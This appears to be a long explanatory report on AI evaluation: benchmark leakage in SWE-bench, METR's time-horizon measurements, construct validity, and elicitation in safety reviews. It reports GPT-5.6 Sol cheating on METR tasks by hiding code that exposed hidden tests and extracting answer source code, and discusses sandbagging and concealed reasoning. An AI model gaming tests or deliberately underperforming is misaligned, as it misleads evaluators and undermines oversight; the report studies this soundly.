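Memory is only one possible explanation. OpenAI described these tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a strong programmer could probably solve some of the merely difficult ones by guessing a name from the project's conventions. Developers have also repaired some of the tasks' software environments. Similarly, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify. In its reasoning,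 the model correctly suggested that the parameter may have been added around Django 4.1. It had apparently learned this from public material about the project, as a human Django developer might have.

### How much SWE-bench Verified has leaked

OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns per task to find out what they remembered of the benchmark. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the description and the corrected code, including line numbers. GPT-5 had the answers and could have given them away, so a second model checked the worst cases for hints, and people then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

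*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) estimates how widespread this is by giving each model a task's identification number and a few fragments of the problem, without the project's files, and asking what it can recall. Every model tested showed signs of leakage on more than 65% of tasks and recalled parts of the fix or tests on more than 18% of them.

The 18% is better evidence than the 65%, because the larger figure includes tasks where a model only named the right file or function, which models can often guess. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% of the time for tasks from elsewhere, so a model may name the right file without having memorized anything. The same paper cites a manual review which found that, for about a third of successful fixes, the solution was in the bug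 report or its comments, so models could have copied it rather than memorized it.

None of these studies measures how many points leakage adds to a score. OpenAI did find that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen in training. Ganhotra (2026) recounts in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that on two older coding tests, HumanEval and MBPP, models did 32% to 62.5% better on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones. Familiar problems may also be easier, so leakage may not account for the whole gap.

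OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. Anthropic was still reporting them in June. Epoch AI still publishes results on 484 of the tasks, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page is now labelled "Flawed". Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the fix, so a model can't look up the answer during the test, but it could still remember the answer from training.

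The benchmark can still separate models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6%, 6.4 points below Claude Fable 5, a gap of more than three standard errors on 500 tasks. But Fable 5 may be better at programming or may have better recall of old Python projects, and the score does not measure how much each contributes to the gap.

### Harder tasks

The usual response to saturation is a harder test, which spreads the models out again. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from the coding company Cognition, compares six models on the old and new versions of the company's own benchmark. Scores ranged from 47.0% to 54.6% on the old version and from 23.9% to 45.5% on the new one, so the spread almost tripled. The new version's reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average, and its grading is stricter. The models' order also changed, with SWE-2 falling from third to last. Cognition had also added new kinds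 of work, such as security patches, so the wider spread may partly reflect a different mix of skills.

Replacement benchmarks may not tell models apart for long. ARC-AGI-2 replaced the puzzles that Akhtar and colleagues praised for their durability, and by August 2026 the best score on it was 92.5%. The best score on its successor, ARC-AGI-3, was still 30.2%. On SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

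Harder tasks are also more difficult to write correctly. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after five months because so many of the tasks were broken. A separate audit of the whole set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. SWE-Bench Pro thus shared two problems with the benchmark it replaced, faulty tests and access to the answers, although OpenAI had found less evidence of memorised fixes.

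### Fresh, hidden and screened tasks

New tasks address leakage more directly. LiveCodeBench collects programming problems and records when each was published, so evaluators can test a model only on problems that appeared after its training data ends. The benchmark needs a continual supply of new problems, and scores from different months are hard to compare unless someone checks that the new problems are as difficult as the old ones.

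Hidden tasks avoid that problem because the test can stay the same. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark built on private code licensed from companies. The best model solved 38.8%, far below the scores on public coding tests. Leakage may explain the gap by inflating the public scores, but the private tasks may also be harder. The benchmark has only ten tasks, so if the model always succeeded on some and always failed on the others, the 95% interval would be about 30 points either way, however many times it tried each one.

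Outsiders also cannot inspect a hidden test for faults. Ganhotra objects to the internal benchmarks that now appear in product announcements, such as OpenAI's "Expert-SWE", on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1%. OpenAI gave no information about the tasks and no results for other companies' models. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to have an audit trail covering how people reviewed the tasks, which requirements the tests leave unstated, how they checked for leaks, and what the models score on any cleaner subset. Developers of hidden benchmarks could publish much of this without revealing the tasks. Ganhotra also criticises OpenAI for not releasing its task-by-task verdicts for the two coding benchmarks it audited. Without them, other evaluators cannot simply drop the bad tasks and rescore their models.

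Developers can also keep a public test and remove the tasks that a model seems to remember. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic screened three SWE-bench sets this way and excluded the flagged tasks from its headline scores for Claude Opus 4.7. The paper also screens its own benchmark's tasks by comparing successful solutions with the original human code. Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 0.10 and 0.16 on the two similarity measures, well below the levels expected from memorisation. These scores are evidence against copied text, but a model can remember the idea behind a fix and write it differently.

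*Cross-Context Verification* proposes another check, giving a model the same task in several separate sessions. Solutions the model works out should vary somewhat between sessions, while a memorised solution should stay the same. But on an easy task with one obvious fix, solutions the model worked out could also look identical.

### Larger tests

A larger test can reveal smaller differences between models, but halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks, and expert-written tasks are expensive. To separate scores of 99.2% and 98.2% at the 95% level without pairing the models' results on each problem, MATH-500 would need about 980 problems instead of 500. A gap half as wide would require roughly four times that number.

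A larger benchmark might still be of little use when models fail only one or two problems in a hundred, because a few wrong answers in the key could account for the whole gap between their scores. Extra tasks of the same difficulty also cannot show how a model might do on harder ones. Adding tasks helps more when scores are in the middle of the range, where one model can still solve many tasks that another cannot.

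Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark creators publish the uncertainty and spread of the top scores along with the best score, and that they decide in advance when to revise or retire a test. OpenAI had no such rule for SWE-bench Verified, which was the standard measure of coding ability for 18 months before the company withdrew its support.

### Reading capability from solved tasks

A saturated benchmark may still contain information that the score leaves out. Two models can both solve a task, one directly and the other after several mistakes. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers from LASR Labs, the AI Security Institute and elsewhere, tests whether transcripts of solved tasks can show which model is more capable.

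The researchers simulated saturation with models whose results they already knew. They grouped the models by half-year of release and counted a task as saturated for a given half-year if the three strongest models from the previous one had all solved it. They measured each new model's capability on the remaining, harder tasks, using the same kind of statistical model from educational testing that Bulut used. Then they tried to predict that capability using only transcripts of saturated tasks that the new model had solved. The main experiment covered 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026 in science, mathematics, coding and cyber security.

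They compared four methods, each calibrated on the older models. One used simple features such as length, and another turned each transcript into a list of numbers that represents its text. In the other two, a language model either scored each transcript or compared two transcripts and chose the one that gave more evidence of capability. Pairwise comparison worked best by far, with a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 0.86 to 1.01 for the other methods and 1.37 for a baseline that used no transcripts. Its typical error was about 0.5 units on the capability scale, compared with about 1.2 for the baseline.

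However, the baseline is easy to beat. It predicts that every new model will have the average capability of the previous half-year's models, which in effect assumes no progress. The reported fivefold reduction in error would probably be smaller against a forecast that continued the recent trend. The improvement was statistically significant only in coding, where the error fell from 2.14 to 0.14, and in cyber security, where it fell from 1.39 to 0.26.

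The judge relied on different parts of the transcript in different fields. Removing the models' reasoning raised the error three- to fourfold in coding, cyber security and science. Removing their tool calls raised it by a similar amount in cyber security but made no difference in coding. The effect of removing reasoning matters for outside evaluators because companies often withhold it. In a further test on coding, however, pairwise judging without any reasoning beat the baseline for all six closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

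The method failed badly on the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025. These models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they were much better at mathematics than their predecessors. The judge underestimated all five that the researchers tested, by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Its mean squared error was 6.20 for these models, compared with 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period. Hiding the reasoning only roughly halved the error. An evaluator who relied on this method would have underestimated models the most just when their capabilities jumped, which is a dangerous mistake.

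Transcripts do not remove the need for new tasks either, because the judge needs older models for comparison, and those models have to be measured on tasks that not all of them can solve. SWE-bench is also one of the study's three coding benchmarks, so leaked solutions could affect both the transcripts given to the judge and the capability it is meant to predict.

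## Measuring the length of task an AI agent can finish

When a harder benchmark replaces a saturated one, the record of progress is interrupted, because 80% on the old test has no fixed relation to 80% on the new one. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, devised a scale that is meant to remain usable when benchmarks change. It rates an AI agent by the length of task the agent can finish, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its success rate is 50%.

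### From timed people to a time horizon

METR applied the method to 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). The shortest tasks include looking up a fact, and longer ones include training a classifier. People and AI agents get the same written instructions for each task, and the same program marks their answers as a success or a failure.

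METR recruits software engineers and times their attempts at each task, typically about four per task. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. For example, times of 1, 2 and 4 hours give a mean of 2 hours. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded.

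Each agent then attempts the tasks, usually several times each. Its success rate tends to fall as the human time grows, and METR fits a logistic curve to that fall:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The number α reflects the agent's ability, and the slope β is how much the log-odds of success drop each time the task length doubles. At p = 50% the log-odds are zero, so the 50% horizon is the length at which β log₂ t equals α. Many tasks are variants of one another, so METR gives less weight to each task in a large family. A family of nine tasks counts three times as much as a task with no variants.

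Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The task must therefore be 1.386/0.6 = 2.31 doublings shorter than 4 hours. Since 2 to the power 2.31 is about 5, the 80% horizon is about 48 minutes. A 95% chance requires tasks of about 8 minutes. Success declines gradually on longer tasks, and the agent would still complete about 35% of 8-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks. Success rates on these longer tasks are more relevant to the risk of a single successful cyberattack, and the 80% and 95% horizons are more relevant to whether the agent can give dependable help.

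The calculation of a 4-hour horizon leaves out the agent's own running time, which could be ten minutes or two days. The horizon also does not show that the agent can do half of the 4-hour jobs in an engineer's ordinary work. The 228 tasks are technical and come with full instructions and an automatic scorer, while ordinary work also includes vague requests, half-remembered decisions and colleagues who disagree about what they want.

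### Longer tasks and stronger models

Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in March 2025 with a suite of 170 tasks. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a leading model that spring, had a horizon of about an hour, so the suite's 14 tasks of eight hours or more seemed sufficient to measure much better models. By the end of the year, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was almost five hours, and the upper end of its 95% confidence interval was 4.4 times that estimate.

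METR responded in January 2026 with a larger suite, described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly to fix confusing instructions, faulty scorers and tasks that an agent could easily game. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell to 2.3 times its estimate. But METR had timed people successfully on only 5 of those 31 tasks. The lengths of the other 26 were estimates, so the longest tasks were also the least well measured.

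METR moved from its own harness to the AI Security Institute's Inspect at the same time. On the old tasks, two of five models scored significantly higher in METR's harness. On the new suite, three models had nearly the same time horizons in both harnesses.

The new tasks also changed the trend. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The models had not changed, so the apparent speed-up came from the choice of tasks and, to some extent, from METR's decision to re-estimate only 14 of its 33 models. METR thinks the new tasks probably follow a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, although that comparison reuses the old estimates for the earliest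 models.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the larger suite "now nearly saturated". In January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had put the horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and that model came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. She did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite had few very long tasks and people had often guessed their lengths.

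METR estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, as at least 16 hours and called that "the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks", according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. The table gives the estimates on the January 2026 suite.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
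| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.0 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 6.5 |

Saturation widens the intervals on this scale. To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length, and it had almost none that were long enough for the newest models. The intervals for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview overlap almost completely, so the suite could not reliably rank them.

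Nguyen and Fithian note that the January plot ended with Mythos in May 2026. METR's new version came out six months later. METR keeps its current figures on the page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it warns that limited capacity may delay a measurement or make it skip a release.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR did try to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but it was again short of long tasks, and the model cheated. METR defines cheating as getting a better result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

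METR usually marks such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a difference equal to 16 months of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR later found.

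Each rule for scoring cheating can mislead. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it did not use. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, because GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on them. The wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so even the 11.3-hour estimate might have been different with another prompt.

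METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. That is a reasonable way to reach a judgment under pressure, but it is weaker than a measurement. An evaluator who uses the trend to judge what a new model can do is likely to miss a model that departs from it, and finding such models is one of the main reasons to test.

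OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text before publication. METR says the staff checked only for confidential information and that it changed no conclusions at their request. OpenAI would still have had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The November 2026 update

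By September METR was using a different kind of test. It had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release and evaluated it on five tasks (METR, 2026). One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another used a collection of conceptual arguments that people had rated for quality.

A new version of the time horizon followed on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evidence on public models that could speed up AI research. METR had investigated the same question from inside one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

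The new suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is almost twice as fast as the seven-month doubling in the 2025 paper but slower than the 89 days METR calculated in January for models since 2024.

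A working week is about 40 hours, more than twice the longest horizon the previous suite could measure. In January, Cotra gave a one-in-five chance that the longest horizon would exceed about 40 hours by the end of 2026. After Opus 4.6 appeared, she guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours and doubted that her colleagues could build tasks to measure it, though they did build a longer suite. The November figure is at the high end of her first forecast and well below her second, although the change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

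Models did worse where success depended on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tests. In one, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. In the other, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful.

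METR's ratings of models on evaluation design have improved. According to Newsroom America, models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar", while newer ones such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". But Faisal reported that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. A design might pass METR's bar and still not be one its staff would want to use, but either way the best models are close to the bar, and at most slightly above it.

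If models could design good evaluations, each new generation would help build the tests for the next, and suites might take less time to produce as capabilities grow. In November 2026 models could help with parts of the work, such as searching transcripts and finding broken tasks, but METR's researchers still had to decide what was worth measuring.

The difference between the two kinds of task plausibly arises from how developers train models. They reward correct answers, which is easy in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer at once, but much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as with the choice of a research direction. Evaluators face the same difficulty when they score such work. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the Holistic Agent Leaderboard study, welcomed the more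 creative tests and said that much more work was needed.

### How far the frontier moves while a suite is being built

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). *METR time horizons now 10x year* gives the same rate for recent models, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. Suppose a test suite takes a year to build, and its tasks are three times as long as the best model can handle when work begins. At the older rate, models would reach that length just as the suite was finished, but at the current rate they would reach it in less than six months.

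If the horizon is 40 hours today, someone building a suite of 160-hour tasks has only about seven months before the best models complete half of them. After a year the horizon would be 400 hours. A suite meant to stay useful for a year after it is finished needs tasks a hundred times as long as today's horizon, or 4,000 hours, which is two years of work for one person. No current agent could do such tasks often enough to expose faults in them, as agents did with SWE-Bench Pro.

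All this assumes the trend continues, and it may not. But recent history fits the calculation fairly well. METR took ten months to go from its first suite to its second, and the second was nearly saturated within weeks.

Money is another constraint. Suppose engineers who earn $100 an hour make four attempts at each of 30 tasks, and each attempt takes 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. The total is 30 × 4 × 160 = 19,200 hours, or $1.92 million. If half the attempts fail and the evaluator wants four successes per task, the cost doubles to $3.84 million. These figures are illustrative and leave out the cost of writing the tasks. With 8-hour tasks, four attempts at each would cost $96,000. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* says that academics in 2024 were shocked when GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, cost about $100,000.

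An AI company could easily afford $4 million, but even if an evaluator hires more engineers and times them in parallel, each one still needs a month for a 160-hour task. On the current trend, time horizons would reach 2,000 hours, a full working year, in about 20 months. Timing people on such tasks would take at least a year, during which the best models' horizons would grow another tenfold. Evaluators would probably have to rely on estimates, or time shorter pieces of the work and add up the results.

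### How much depends on the human times

METR already relies on estimates of how long a person would take for most of its longest tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) objects that METR treats each human time as exactly known, although it may rest on a few attempts or a guess. Including this uncertainty made the intervals around the horizons 14% wider. If the human times were consistently too long or too short by the typical difference between two people, every horizon would move up or down by a factor of 2.3.

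The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because if all the human times are too long by the same factor, the horizons are too, and the growth rate stays the same. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, which biases the times downward, since people who would have needed longer often give up. Accounting for these failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

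A bias that grows with task length would be more serious. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and the doubling time could be wrong. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

### Whether an hour is the same everywhere on the scale

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a flexible curve, shared by all 26 AI systems in their data, to convert human time into difficulty. Their curve was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat. A tenfold increase in human time therefore makes a task only a little harder for an agent when it is from 3 to 30 minutes, but much harder when it is from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

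The models of 2023 to early 2025 crossed that flat stretch, so part of their rapid rise in horizon may have required only a modest gain in ability. This does not apply to later models, whose horizons are on the steeper part. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and their method predicted held-out results better than METR's. METR had tried similar changes itself and reported in a research note that using a single slope for all models improved the predictions, while fitting a separate flexible curve to each model did no better than the single slope.

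Nobody knows whether there is another flat stretch, or a steep one, beyond 16 hours. The January suite has so few tasks of that length that its data could hardly have shown either. Nguyen and Fithian recommend that anyone who extends the scale to longer tasks publish the conversion from time to difficulty along with the horizons.

A broader objection applies to nearly every capability score. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks can show that one model is better than another but not how many times better. METR's scale answers part of this objection because it uses hours of human work, a unit that exists outside the test and means something to people who have never seen the tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks, has no such unit. Even on METR's scale, though, a model with ten times the horizon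 is not ten times as capable, and the flat stretch shows why. Calculating the lag is still useful to test builders, who need to know how long the next tasks must be.

### From the suite to real work

The most common criticism is that neatly specified tasks exaggerate what models can do at work. OpenAI has reported that its models perform worse on tasks its own employees assign than on METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to measure the gap. It estimates that METR's chart implies an 80% horizon for the companies' models that is 33 times the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times the horizon at Google.

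Naam also compares an extrapolated frontier horizon of 26.7 hours with OpenAI's figure and gets a ratio of 133, which would put OpenAI's real-work horizon at about 12 minutes. The ratio of 33 is fairer because it compares estimates for the same models. In both comparisons, the larger number is Naam's conversion of Epoch Capabilities Index scores into METR horizons, not a METR measurement, so any error in the conversion affects the ratio.

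Impossible tasks may account for some of the gap, an objection that Naam also discusses. Suppose that 15% of the requests the earlier agent, with its 4-hour horizon and slope of 0.6, gets at work are impossible for anyone to fulfil, whatever their length. To succeed on 80% of all requests, it must succeed on 94% of the possible ones. Its 80% horizon falls from 48 minutes to about 10, although its ability has not changed. An 80% threshold is very sensitive to impossible requests, and real work probably contains more of them than a suite that METR has checked.

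METR accepts much of this criticism. It has published notes on the time horizon's limitations, and Naam credits it for adding messier tasks in November. Other evaluators have found a similar shortfall. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. A long horizon is therefore weak evidence that a model could replace an employee. It is better evidence about jobs with a clear goal and a quick way to check success, such as breaking into a computer network.

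## What a score can prove, and how safety arguments are built and reviewed

The gap between METR's tasks and everyday work is a problem of construct validity, because people can mistake the time horizon for a measure of something broader. Other benchmarks have names that make this mistake more likely.

### A bias test that tracks reasoning

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, consists of multiple-choice questions about short stories. A story might mention a young man and an old man who applied for the same computing job, and the question might be which of them struggled with the software. If the story doesn't include the answer, the right choice is that there is not enough information. A companion version of the story includes the answer.

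A model can lose marks either by relying on the stereotype about old people or by misreading the story. Accuracy also doesn't show how many of the mistakes follow the stereotype. If two models each get 80 questions out of 100 right, one may follow the stereotype in all 20 of its mistakes and the other in only 10.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmarks deserve their labels. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety, and ranked the models on each one. Then they calculated the rank correlation ρ between every two benchmarks, which is 1 if both put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. A bias test should agree with other bias tests more than it agrees with tests of something else. For a benchmark with a doubtful label, such as BBQ, they compared:

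average |ρ| with reasoning benchmarks − average |ρ| with the other bias benchmarks

A positive value suggests that "reasoning" would be the better label, and BBQ's accuracy score did agree more with the reasoning benchmarks. This doesn't prove that BBQ measures only reasoning, because safety benchmarks that share a label often agree poorly with each other, and flaws in the other bias tests may partly explain the result. But a new model could improve its BBQ accuracy through better reading comprehension alone, without becoming less biased. That matters because, as Desai and colleagues note, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

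### The review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how benchmark developers handle construct validity. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers, published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Twenty-nine experts then kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. They recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks and scoring it used, and what its developers claimed from the results.

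Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be. About 41% of the benchmarks therefore had a widely accepted definition. Just over half (53.4%) gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

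These percentages are less exact than they look. Two reviewers coded 46 of the papers separately, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The review may also miss benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Authors should define the phenomenon precisely, and stop unrelated skills, such as following an awkward answer format, from affecting the score. The test items should represent the whole range of the task. For example, AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a score on its questions would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Authors who reuse old data should explain its weaknesses, and all authors should check for leaked items and keep some items back. They should also report uncertainty,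 study models' errors, and explain why the test is a valid measure of the phenomenon.

The researchers apply this advice to GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems. They consider it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but a less clearly valid test of "logical reasoning", which people also use it to measure. Its creators did no error analysis, and models did significantly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because the original problems had leaked into training data.

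It is hard to tell whether practice has improved since 2024. The repair of SWE-Bench Pro included paired comparisons and confidence intervals, but in mid-2026 records in the Every Eval Ever collection still often omitted the token limit. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing, which only 35.2% of the papers in the 2025 review had done themselves. But their collection includes older benchmarks such as BBQ, from 2022, so it is better evidence about the benchmarks people use than about how people now write new ones.

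### Putting many tests on one scale

Among capability benchmarks, Desai and colleagues found that tests of "knowledge" and tests of "reasoning" often rank models about as similarly as two tests of reasoning do. This is bad for the labels, but it helps anyone who wants to combine many benchmarks into a single measure of capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this by assuming that model m's score on benchmark b follows

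score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI finds the values that best reproduce a large table of scores. The table has many gaps because no model has taken every test.

Suppose α is 1 for both an old test and a new one, and a model scores 88% on the old test and 12% on the new one. The log-odds of those scores are about +2 and −2, so the new test is 4 units harder. A second model takes only the old test and scores 95%, which puts it 2.9 units above that test's difficulty. A third takes only the new test and scores 25%, which puts it 1.1 units below the new test's difficulty, and so 2.9 units above the old one's. The index therefore rates the second and third models as equal,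 although they never took the same test.

This is useful when benchmarks saturate. A model that improves from 98% to 99% on the old test gains 0.7 units on the scale. On the new test, the same 0.7-unit gain would raise its score from about 48% to 65%, which is much easier to detect. As long as some models take both tests, the scale can still be used after people abandon the old test.

The index assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Desai and colleagues, who used a simpler, related formula on individual questions, warn that this assumption probably fails for some benchmarks. The index also works badly for specialised models. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", an unreleased model it planned to use only internally. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by Mowshowitz, says the model was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of the index, or about a month's progress.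 But on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic left out general skills the model did not need.

Estimated rates of progress also depend on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. If the scale is stretched at the top, the same scores show faster recent progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example from METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic. In METR's main analysis, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

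### Why a failed test proves little

Every benchmark score, and every index built from such scores, also depends on elicitation, the testers' effort to get the model's best performance. A failure is evidence that the model can't do the task only to the extent that the testers tried the methods that matter.

In a 2025 report on the risk of sabotage, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR objected that Anthropic had published no results with very expensive scaffolds, such as one that takes a vote among 1,000 attempts. METR thought it plausible that such a scaffold could make the model reliable on many software tasks that take an hour.

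Repeated attempts alone can make a model much more likely to solve a task. If it succeeds in 10% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Someone still has to recognise the successful attempt, which is hard when no program can check the result.

Poor elicitation matters less when there is a wide margin between a model's measured abilities and the abilities that would make it dangerous. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4 partly because reliable work on hour-long tasks would still fall far short of what serious sabotage requires. That margin shrinks with each generation of models, and METR advised Anthropic to develop ways to establish an upper bound on the abilities of models that can do tasks of tens or hundreds of hours.

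Outside testers also need to know what the developer knows. METR asks companies to complete an "assurance checklist", which it first used with OpenAI's GPT-5. The company states whether METR's access is enough to match the best performance the company has seen internally, whether the model has abilities that depend on tools METR hasn't seen, and whether any training would have quietly reduced a relevant skill. A company could answer wrongly, so METR asked to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's answers. It interviewed only one before publishing and found no substantial inconsistencies.

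Follow-up questions exposed one mistake. Anthropic had first said that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to hide its thinking. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic argued that its heavy training for reliability would make sandbagging difficult, and that a model would gain little from appearing weak, since people would then give it less to do. METR replied that training on short tasks might not prevent sandbagging on long ones, and that a model could benefit from hiding its abilities until a better opportunity came. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning with helping to establish that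 the model was unlikely to be sandbagging. The review also caught many cases of cheating.

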